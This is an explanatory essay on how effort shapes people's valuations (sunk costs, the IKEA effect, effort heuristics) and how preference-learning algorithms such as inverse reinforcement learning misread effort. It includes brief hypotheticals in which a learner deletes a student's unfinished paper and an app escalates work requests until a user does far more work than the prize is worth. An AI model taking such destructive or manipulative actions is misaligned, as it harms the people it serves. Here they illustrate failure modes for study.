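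The predictions also depended on how the researchers asked. Participants in the second experiment no longer expected the robot to keep the hard-won rock. In two further experiments, each person judged only one kind of agent, and the results differed from the main ones and from each other. In one of them, people thought a chicken would be more likely than a robot to stick with what it had worked for. Howard and colleagues attributed some of this to flaws in the method. But the clear ranking of agents may partly come from showing people all seven at once, which encourages them to look for differences.

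A more basic problem is that Pax's effort could also have revealed a preference. Pax was willing to work hard for one rock, but we know only that the other was worth a little work. Participants who suspected that the rocks differed in some invisible way, such as weight, could have concluded that Pax had wanted the hard-to-get rock more all along. That reading doesn't easily explain why participants made an exception for chickens, since a chicken that struggled to get a rock presumably wanted it too. Still, participants were never asked what Pax had wanted beforehand.

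The result also doesn't show how much value people think effort adds. When two rocks are identical, even a slight attachment to one is enough to decide between them, so someone who thinks effort adds 1 per cent to a rock's value can be as sure of the answer as someone who thinks it adds 50. This may be why the result fits the survey by Mochon and colleagues, in which nearly everyone said they would pay more for a product that came assembled. People can know that effort creates some attachment and still not expect it to outweigh the bother of assembly.

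### What children expect

Children take some years to predict that people will favor objects that were harder to get. In *Blind to Bias?* (Sehl, Friedman and Denison, 2021), 185 five- and six-year-olds and 117 adults heard about characters who had collected two identical objects. Adults expected the character to keep the one that had been hard to get, while children chose at random. Children also chose at random when they imagined making the choice themselves, and when somebody else had done the work. An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Young Children Do Not Anticipate That Sunk Costs Lead to Irrational Choices*, found the same difference between adults and children aged four to six.

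The children did notice the effort, since they expected a character who had not yet collected anything to go for the object that was easier to get. In *Emotions before actions* (2024), children aged four to seven and adults both expected characters to feel sadder about objects that had been hard to get, but only the adults expected characters to keep those objects. Young children therefore seem to know that past effort affects feelings without concluding that it will affect choices.

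Asking children about effort can help them predict that someone will keep the thing that was harder to get. Sehl, Denison and Friedman (2024), in *Do children predict the sunk cost bias if prompted to consider effort*, told 180 children aged five to seven about a boy who had climbed into a small hole and a big one to fetch two rocks. Before predicting which rock he would keep, some children said which had been harder to get, others said which he would be sadder to lose, and others said which had come from the bigger hole. The answer was the same rock each time, so all three questions drew attention to it. Children asked about the hole still chose at random, but those asked about effort began to expect the boy to keep the harder-to-get rock at just under six years old. Questions about sadness helped only from about six and a half, and less clearly. Sehl (2025), in *The development of the sunk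 cost bias*, adds that questions about waste helped from around seven, though not in every experiment.

Some earlier studies seem to show children predicting the effect without help, or failing to show it at much later ages, but both are hard to interpret. In one that Sehl and colleagues review, 7- to 14-year-olds heard about a character who had nearly finished an art project and then had a better idea. They expected the character to stick with the old idea, but as Sehl and colleagues point out, that option also left less work, and the new idea meant erasing the drawing. In another, children aged 7 to 15 imagined working hard on a drawing for an exhibition, then quickly making one they liked more. They split evenly on which to submit, which Sehl and colleagues take as a sign that effort didn't matter. But children who ignored effort should have submitted the drawing they liked more, so an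 even split could mean that effort did matter.

Children seem to value what they worked for before they expect other people to do the same. Five- and six-year-olds in the foam-monster experiments valued the monster they had built more than an identical one, and six-year-olds gave away fewer of the rewards they had worked hard for. At about the same age, children don't spontaneously expect effort to make anyone else more attached to a rock. But a child can become attached to what she worked for without knowing that people do. Children's failure to predict the effect therefore doesn't justify Howard and colleagues' suggestion that their adult participants were mistaken to expect it in a six-year-old.

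### Effort as a sign of quality

Observers may also take the effort behind a product as a sign of its quality, a rule of thumb psychologists call the effort heuristic. Kruger and colleagues tested it in 2004 by asking people to judge a poem. According to the encyclopedia entry *Effort heuristic*, participants who read that the poet had spent 18 hours on it rated it more highly, and thought it worth more money, than those who read that it had taken 4. In a second experiment, people judged two paintings by the same artist. Half read that one had taken 4 hours and the other 26, and half read the reverse, so that differences between the paintings would cancel out. Big Think reports the same result as for the poem.

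Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, and a catalogue of replications, *The effort heuristic*, records the outcome as mixed. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result, and a revised version of the poem experiment with people from a different online panel gave mixed results. The heuristic may depend on comparison, since people judged two paintings but only one poem. It is hard to tell whether 18 hours is a long time to spend on a poem without another poem to compare it with.

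For some products, signs of effort may count against the maker. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied amateurs' everyday creative drawings and described an "effort-derogation effect". One possible reason is that a modest drawing looks less impressive if the person struggled to make it.

These experiments varied hours rather than effort, and they measured observers' opinions of the poem, not what the poet wanted. But people can use the same rule of thumb to judge the results of their own work. In the stair experiment by Marcowski and colleagues, for example, people looking back may have judged the mug by the number of stairs they had supposedly climbed for it, as they might judge a stranger's painting by the hours spent on it.

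### Moral credit

People who try harder seem more moral, even when the extra effort achieves nothing. Celniker and colleagues (2023) call this effort moralisation and ran eight studies of it. One study describes two factory workers, Justin and Mark, who both work as fast as they can. Each makes about six widgets an hour, 96 per cent of them flawless, but the work is easy for Justin and hard for Mark. Tissot and Roth repeated this study in Germany and Mexico in *Is it Worth the Hustle?*

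| How much higher participants rated Mark, the worker who finds the job hard (standard deviations) | Celniker and colleagues | Tissot and Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Core goodness, such as honesty | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Commitment to values, such as dedication | 0.76 | 0.23 |

The effect appeared again in the replication, but it was smaller, particularly for commitment. The replication's figures come from 682 of its 973 participants. Tissot and Roth excluded the rest for reasons that included failing attention checks and not seeing Mark as the harder worker, so the figures describe people who accepted that he worked harder.

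Although participants gave Mark moral credit, they thought him clearly less competent than Justin (5.23 against 6.12 on a seven-point scale). Germans thought the two deserved about the same pay, and Mexicans thought Justin deserved slightly more. *See me, judge me, pay me* tested judgments of paid work with 859 people and of caring for others with 701. Participants again gave moral credit for high effort at work, but the results for care were mixed. Effort made no difference to the pay they suggested, and they said they would be happier to be assigned the partner who found the task easy. Celniker and colleagues had found the opposite preference when participants chose their partners.

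Some of this credit is reasonable if observers infer people's motives from the effort they make. Assuming the two men earn the same wage, Mark puts up with more to earn it. Justin might be just as dedicated, but easy work gives him no chance to show it. Tissot and Roth describe earlier research by Bigman and Tamir (2016) that fits this reading. In that research, greater effort made good people seem better and bad people seem worse, as we would expect if effort shows how much someone wants to do what they are doing.

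But Mark may only need the money. And if observers were inferring motivation, his effort should have improved their opinion of his dedication much more than their opinion of his honesty. It did in the original study, but in the replication the gain in core goodness was, if anything, larger than the gain in dedication. People seem to approve of Mark in general, beyond what they can infer from his effort.

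People may also approve of persistence. Howard and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dorison and colleagues in which people put more trust in those who honoured sunk costs. That would give anyone who cares about their reputation a good reason to stay with a failing project.

### Telling keenness from attachment

No observer in these experiments was asked to separate how much someone wanted a thing before working for it from how much the work added to that desire. The participants who predicted Pax's choice could have been thinking of either, and those who judged Mark rated his character without saying how much he wanted the job. An observer may know that effort can create attachment and still attribute all of a climber's fondness for her mug to how much she wanted it before she climbed the stairs.

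The two-price design from Zambia suggests a way to find out. Each observer would read about one of three women, all of whom own identical standard mugs. Anna agreed to climb 270 stairs for hers and climbed them. Beth agreed to the same climb, but the experimenter then unexpectedly let her take the lift. Nobody asked Carla to climb, and she took the lift. The observer would estimate the lowest price at which the woman they read about would sell her mug.

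Suppose observers say 20 zloty for Anna, 17 for Beth and 12 for Carla. Beth and Carla did equally little work, so the 5 zloty difference between them is what observers infer from Beth's willingness to climb. Anna and Beth were equally willing, so the 3 zloty difference between them is what observers think the climb itself added. Observers who treated effort purely as a sign of an existing preference would give the same figure for Anna and Beth.

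The lift might complicate matters, as the surprise discount could in Zambia, if observers imagine that Beth is grateful for it and so likes the mug more. Researchers would also need to ask observers what each woman would have paid before she knew about any stairs. An observer who again gives Anna the higher figure has misread the story, because what happened after both women agreed is not evidence of which was keener to begin with.

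## What goes wrong when a learner reads preference from effort

Someone who wonders why a woman climbed 270 stairs for a mug can ask her or imagine making the climb. A program that infers preferences usually has only a record of her choices and a formula for how people choose. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program (the learner) computes which rewards would make those choices most likely. Engineers use this method when they can't spell out a machine's goal, such as cleaning a table properly.

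In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how people trade off distance, traffic, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Effort is hard for a learner to interpret because a cyclist who takes a steep road may want the view from the top or the climb itself.

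### Noisy choices

If a learner assumed that people always take the better option, a single slip of attention could contradict every possible estimate of what they want. Most learners therefore assume that people usually take the better option, and slip more often when the options are close. Suppose a woman can have a prize worth *v* to her by doing *e* units of work, each of which costs her *k*. The chance that she accepts is then

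*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*v* − *ke*))),

which rises with β(*v* − *ke*). The number β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 0 she might as well toss a coin, and if it is very large she practically always takes the better option. The model of how human observers reason about effort uses the same rule, with 1/κ in place of β.

Take a job of 10 units, with *k* and β both equal to 1. A woman who values the prize at 12 accepts 88 per cent of the time, and one who values it at 8 accepts 12 per cent of the time. The learner works backwards with

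*v* = *ke* + (1/β) ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)),

so if she accepts 88 per cent of such offers, it infers that the prize is worth 12. But if β is really 2, the same record means that the prize is worth only 11, and any error in *k* affects the answer ten times over.

Rawat and Rust point out that economists have used the same formula since before inverse reinforcement learning existed, but interpret the noise differently. They assume that the person choosing makes no mistakes, and that her choices look random only because she knows things the researcher doesn't, such as that her knee hurts today.

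The next three examples use invented figures. In each, the learner assumes that a unit of work costs 1, and β is large enough that noise has no effect.

### Illustration 1: she enjoys the work

A woman does 10 units of work for a prize. The learner assumes each unit costs her 1, so it infers that the prize is worth at least 10 to her. But each unit also gives her 0.6 of pleasure, which makes its net cost 0.4. The learner can safely infer only that the prize is worth at least 4.

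More offers of the same kind don't reveal the mistake. If the prize is worth 5, she will accept any job of up to 12.5 units and refuse anything longer. The learner sees a sharp cut-off and puts the value at 12.5. It overestimates every prize by the same factor of 2.5, so it still ranks prizes correctly as long as she earns them all by the same kind of work. The learner goes wrong when it compares them with money, or with prizes that require work she doesn't enjoy.

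If each unit gives her 1.2 of pleasure, she will do the 10 units even for a prize worth as little as −2 to her. Her effort then sets no useful lower bound on the prize's value, because it doesn't show that she wants the prize at all. A household robot that did the job to spare her 10 units of cost would leave her 2 worse off.

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and read effort as enjoyment. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline after many late nights. A learner that doesn't account for people underestimating how long work takes might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. It might then delete the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

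### Illustration 2: the work adds value

Now suppose that she doesn't enjoy the work. She does 10 units of work for an object worth 10.5 to her, and afterwards she values it at 13.5. Someone offers her 13 in money for it, and she refuses. The learner infers that such objects are worth at least 13 to her, and wrongly predicts that she would do 13 units of work to replace this one if she lost it. A new copy is worth only 10.5 to her until she has worked for it.

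The prediction could come true if she foresaw that working for the new copy would make her fond of it too. But the survey about assembled products suggests that most people don't expect to grow fonder of what they build.

A learner can make a stranger error if it also has data from before she owned such an object. Suppose she refused several times then to do 12 units of work for one. Those refusals imply a value below 12, while her later refusals to sell imply a value above 13. If the learner has equal numbers of each and fits a single value, the best fit is 12.5, which is too high for her choices before the work and too low for those after it. If it also estimates β from the same choices, the best fit is 0, meaning that she chooses at random, even though her choices were perfectly consistent within each period.

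### Illustration 3: she counts what she has already spent

Suppose a person starts a job that takes 17 units of effort, for a prize worth 20 to her. After 8 units, she hears of something better, and the prize is now worth only 6 to her. Finishing would take another 9 units, so she would stop if she ignored the effort she had already put in. But she counts half of that effort as a reason to go on, and because 6 + 4 is more than 9, she finishes. The learner infers that the prize is worth at least 9 to her. It would then wrongly predict that she would accept a new job offering the same prize for 8 units, when she would turn it down because the prize is worth only 6 to her.

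A learner that knew she counted half of past costs would subtract 4 from its lower bound and correctly conclude that the prize is worth at least 5. The same correction does harm when it isn't needed. Suppose another woman ignores past costs and finishes because the prize is still worth 14 to her. The learner subtracts 4, guesses that the prize is worth about 7, and cancels the job to save her 9 units of work, so she loses the prize.

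A learner could easily make this mistake, because attrition bias can look just like a sunk-cost effect. In the example of 1,000 hypothetical waits, nobody cared about time already spent, yet the share of waits that continued rose from 70 to 76 to 81 per cent. Each rise adds a little under 0.3 to the log-odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). People who gave a fixed weight to every past stage would produce the same even steps, so a learner's sunk-cost term would fit the data very well.

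### When the learner also sets the work

These errors can compound if the learner decides how much work to ask for. Suppose an app tries to measure how much a user values a prize by asking for more work each time she accepts. The prize is worth 6 to her throughout, she counts half of past costs, and she believes each new request is the last.

| Work already done | Most she would now accept | New request | Value the learner infers |
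|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | at least 5 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 8 | at least 8 |
| 13 | 12.5 | 12 | at least 12 |
| 25 | 18.5 | 18 | at least 18 |

She ends up doing 43 units of work for a prize worth 6. This can happen even if the app wasn't designed to exploit her, because asking for more work until someone refuses is a sensible way to measure how much they value something. A real user would probably stop believing the app after a round or two, and the evidence that past mental effort makes people persist is weak, so the work would rarely exceed the prize's value by this much. But the app always errs by overestimating how much she values the prize, because each acceptance leads to a larger request, and each larger request adds to her past effort.

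Value added by work can produce a loop that is harder to notice. Suppose the app asks her to keep up a collection she has built, and each unit of work adds 0.3 to what the collection is worth to her. If the number of units the app requests is always half the collection's current value, that value grows by 15 per cent a round, from 10 to about 20 after five rounds. The app's estimate is correct every time, but the app caused the growth it measures. This loop depends on value rising steadily with work. The experiments on the IKEA effect fit a single jump in value when people finish something at least as well, and in that case the growth stops after the first round.

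Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suggest describing a machine as manipulating or overriding someone's preferences when it pushes her towards situations where her behaviour serves her own rewards very badly. The user who does 43 units of work for a prize worth 6 is a clear case. The user with the collection is a case only if the value that the work added isn't one of her rewards.

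If an app gives harder tasks to users who seem keen, its records will show that people who work harder value the prize more, even if the work didn't change how much anyone valued it. The app can avoid mistaking this pattern for an effect of effort by assigning some tasks at random and recording which ones.

### What choices can and can't pin down

As in the stair example, a woman's choices depend on the net cost of her work, which is its cost minus the pleasure she takes in it. The learner can't distinguish a cost of 1 with a pleasure of 0.6 from a cost of 0.4 with no pleasure, however many choices it records, because the net cost is 0.4 in both cases.

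The learner often needs to know only the net cost of effort, which it can measure by offering the person money, whose value it already knows. If she will do up to 10 units of effort for a payment of 4, the net cost is 0.4 per unit, and the learner in Illustration 1 can correct its estimate from 12.5 to 5.

Rawat and Rust show that this is part of a more general limit. Under the noisy-choice rule,

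ln(*P*(*a*)/*P*(*b*)) = β(*Q*(*a*) − *Q*(*b*)),

where *Q* is everything an option is worth, now and later. Choices therefore reveal differences between options but not the value of any one of them. Researchers usually get round this by assuming the value of one option. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, they set the value of stopping to zero.

Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous", since a wrong one gives wrong rewards even in a model that fits the data perfectly. Past effort can make the assumption wrong. If giving up feels like losing 4 to the woman in Illustration 3, she will prefer to finish, which is worth 6 − 9 = −3. A learner that sets the value of giving up to zero will then infer that the prize is worth at least 9 to her, when the correct lower bound is 9 − 4 = 5.

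Another remedy is to observe the same person in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify her rewards, up to a constant. The proof assumes that she follows the noisy-choice rule in both and that her rewards stay the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can infer about a person's wants without assuming how she chooses. They split the person into a reward function *R*, which describes what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. The learner sees only *p*(*R*) = π, where π is what she does in every situation. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever she wants. So even a learner that could predict her every action couldn't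 tell from her actions what she wants.

The woman who finished the 17-unit job might value the prize at 6 and mistakenly count half of her past work. Or she might value the prize the same, dislike abandoning things in proportion to the work she has put in, and make no mistake. These two explanations predict the same choice in every situation. A third possibility is that she wants to avoid the prize and consistently fails to get what she wants.

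Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as scientists normally would, doesn't reveal what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. One very short explanation is that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to imply the same behaviour and also divide it into wants and mistakes. The explanation in which she fails at everything she wants is about as simple as the realistic one, since it only reverses her wants and her way of pursuing them. The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, so they describe part of it as semi-formal.

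The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where it makes no practical difference which of two theories we use if their predictions are identical. With preferences it can make a large difference, because a helper has to do more than predict. A good assistant would talk the woman out of finishing the job if she is making a mistake about her past work, but it should let her finish if she dislikes abandoning things.

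Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which nobody can deduce from observation. Their theorem is less alarming than it sounds, since no one would build a learner that took seriously the idea that people fail at everything. For effort, the problem is telling apart two reasonable explanations, such as a sunk-cost bias and a dislike of abandoning things.

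### Learners that allow for bias

Some learners assume particular biases. The one in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers people's preferences together with their false beliefs and their weakness for immediate rewards. In one example, Alice heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. In another, someone chooses doughnuts on two occasions out of three, yet the learner gives a 59 per cent probability that this person prefers the café. A learner that did not account for temptation would infer a preference for doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain behaviour like Alice's, the participants also rated temptation as the most plausible reason.

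Such a learner can recognise only the biases on its list. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem meant that they had to make some assumption, so they gave one version of their learner the rewards in some tasks and had another start from the assumption that people are close to optimal. They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated agent looking for rewards in a grid.

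| What the learner did | Average share of the possible reward it obtained by acting on what it inferred |
|---|---|
| Assumed that agents choose optimally | 67% |
| Assumed that agents are noisy but unbiased | 80% |
| Learned the biases, knowing some rewards | 90% |
| Learned the biases, starting from near-optimal choice | 86% |
| Learned the biases with neither kind of help | 3% |

All of these learners used a neural network that plans only approximately. With an agent that chose optimally, an exact planner obtained 98 per cent and the bias-learning versions 86 to 89 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. That holds for the agents without random noise. Across all 12 agents, the exact planner averaged only 72 per cent because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones, so learning biases looks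 more useful than they concluded. But their learner could represent only rewards that depend on where an agent is, not on what it does, so it could not represent an agent that enjoyed the walk.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the data. Knowing the type of bias often helped a great deal, even if the learner was wrong about how strong the bias was. For seven of the eight kinds, a learner with the right model could learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, at least at some strength of the bias.

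Sunk costs, which Chan and colleagues didn't simulate, show how this can happen. Suppose that a prize is worth 6 units of work and that 9 units remain every time the learner looks. A woman who ignores her past work always quits, which shows only that the prize is worth less than 9. A woman who counts half of her past work quits if she has done less than 6 units and otherwise continues. A learner that knows her habit can subtract half of those 6 units from 9 and get the prize's value exactly. But if she counts only a quarter, she will switch at 12 units, and a learner that still assumes she counts half will put the value at 3.

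Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case a tiny error in a model of how people choose can produce a huge error in the inference about what they want. They also prove that when people's choices respond smoothly to their rewards, the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most 2/*c* times the error in the model, where *c* measures how sharply the data favour one value over another.

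In the noisy-choice formula, *c* can't exceed β²*P*(1 − *P*) for a single kind of offer. With β equal to 1, the multiplier 2/*c* is therefore at least 8 if she accepts half the time, and at least about 200 if she accepts 99 per cent of the time. The guarantee is weak for a learner that sees only offers she nearly always takes. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data could identify the true rewards. Ignoring 0.6 of pleasure in every unit of work is not a small error.

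All of this work treats people's ways of choosing as fixed. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who are still finding out what their actions lead to. Changes in their choices can be informative, since someone who presses a button, gets a banana and then tries the other button probably wanted an apple. But a learner that assumed these people's way of choosing was fixed learned almost nothing. It gave the true rewards a probability of 4 per cent before seeing any data, and barely more after 181 demonstrations.

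In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner who knows only that a person's choices approach the best ones over time can find out which option she likes best, but not by how much. Someone who always takes the stairs may love them or be indifferent between the stairs and the lift. If the person's choices are also noisy in the standard way, the learner can tell from their frequencies how much she values each option, and the learner's average error shrinks as she learns.

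In both works, the person's knowledge changes while the true rewards stay the same, but in Illustration 2 the value itself changes. A learner that assumes fixed rewards would treat 13.5 as a better estimate of what the object had always been worth, and would make the same wrong prediction about a fresh copy.

None of these works models effort that adds value. Rawat and Rust's survey, published in August 2026, doesn't cover it either, and notes that relatively little research addresses inferring rewards from people who are less than fully rational. A learner could represent this kind of effort by including the past in its description of a situation, since the reward could then depend on the past. A mug that took 270 stairs to get and a mug found on a bench would count as different things. But if people might have climbed any of five different numbers of stairs, the learner would have to estimate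 five values for the mug instead of one, so it would need more data.

### Observations that separate the cases

A learner could tell from certain observations which error it risks making. The table gives the pure cases, but a real person may be a mixture of them.

| Observation | She enjoys the work | The work adds value | She counts past costs | She was keen all along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An easy and a hard route to the same prize | Takes the hard one if the pleasure exceeds the cost | Takes the easy one unless she foresees the added value | Takes the easy one | Takes the easy one |
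| Value of the prize before and after randomly assigned work | No change | Rises | No change | No change |
| Her own copy or a fresh one | No preference | Keeps her own | May keep her own to avoid wasting the work | No preference |
| A surprise change in the cost already paid, with the same work left | No effect | Little effect, unless unfinished things also gain value | Persists more after a higher cost | No effect |

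A person's choice of route shows that she enjoys effort only if the enjoyment outweighs the cost. Someone whose enjoyment offsets half of the cost will still take the easy route, as would someone who doesn't enjoy effort at all, so the learner has to use money to measure her net cost.

Comparing how much someone values an object she built with how much she values an identical one she didn't build can also show whether the work taught her something about her tastes. If building a bookcase made her realise that she likes bookcases, she should value the identical one more too, whereas attachment should raise the value of only the one she built. Children came to value the foam monsters they had built more, while the value they placed on identical ones hardly changed, which suggests attachment.

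She might also keep her own copy to avoid waste. To check, the learner could promise to pass her copy on to someone who will use it, much as leftover cloth was offered to a roofer in the tent experiment. If she still keeps it, waste probably isn't the reason.

Most of these tests require the learner to intervene. A learner that only reads records depends on chance events, such as a lift breaking down on a random day, that make some people climb who hadn't chosen to.

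### A bias to remove or a preference to respect

Suppose the learner has correctly inferred that the object in Illustration 2 was worth 10.5 to the woman before she worked for it and is worth 13.5 now. If she asks the learner to buy her another, it should use 10.5. But if someone breaks the one she has, the learner must either treat the extra 3 in value as a mistake on her part and settle the claim for 10.5, or treat it as part of what she wants and ask for 13.5.

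One reason to leave out the 3 is that she took the job for an object worth 10.5, and if people don't foresee such gains, the extra value played no part in her decision. Another is that anyone who can make her work can also produce the extra value, so a company that counted it could claim to benefit its customers by giving them chores. The extra value may also rest partly on a false belief. People who folded origami cranes expected others to bid about as much for them as they did themselves, but others valued the cranes much less.

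On the other hand, she will miss the object, and a new copy won't fully make up for losing it. We don't usually call it a mistake to prefer one's own wedding ring to an identical one from a shop. Part of the 3 may also be something she learned about herself, as Cushman's account of rationalisation implies. And she needn't believe anything false, since she can know the copies are identical and still want hers.

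Respecting the value that work adds doesn't justify imposing the work, so the worry about chores doesn't settle the matter. In the illustration, 10 units of work cost her 10 and add 3 in value. She ends up 3.5 better off than if she had never had the object, but she would have been 10.5 better off if it had been a gift. Both sides should therefore oppose making her work for it, unless each unit of work adds more value than it costs, but they disagree about what to do once the work is done.

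Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A learner that predicts the smoking perfectly may still fail to identify what this person values. The example suggests a test for the woman's case. The learner could tell her that her work probably made her fonder of the object, and see whether she still wants to keep it. Someone who forced herself through the last 200 pages of a dull novel might well wish she had stopped, but the owner of a home-made bookcase is less likely to wish she liked it less. Value added by work might therefore pass this test, even though many sunk-cost decisions fail it.

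Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to this test, because no observation can show that people's second thoughts are a better guide to their preferences than their first. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some normative assumptions, and a learner could adopt those. People may agree less about effort. Economists usually call it a mistake to honour sunk costs, yet in one experiment people put more trust in those who did.

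The learner could also ask the woman which valuation she wants it to use. But she may say 10.5 before the work and 13.5 after it, so whoever builds the learner still has to decide when it should ask.
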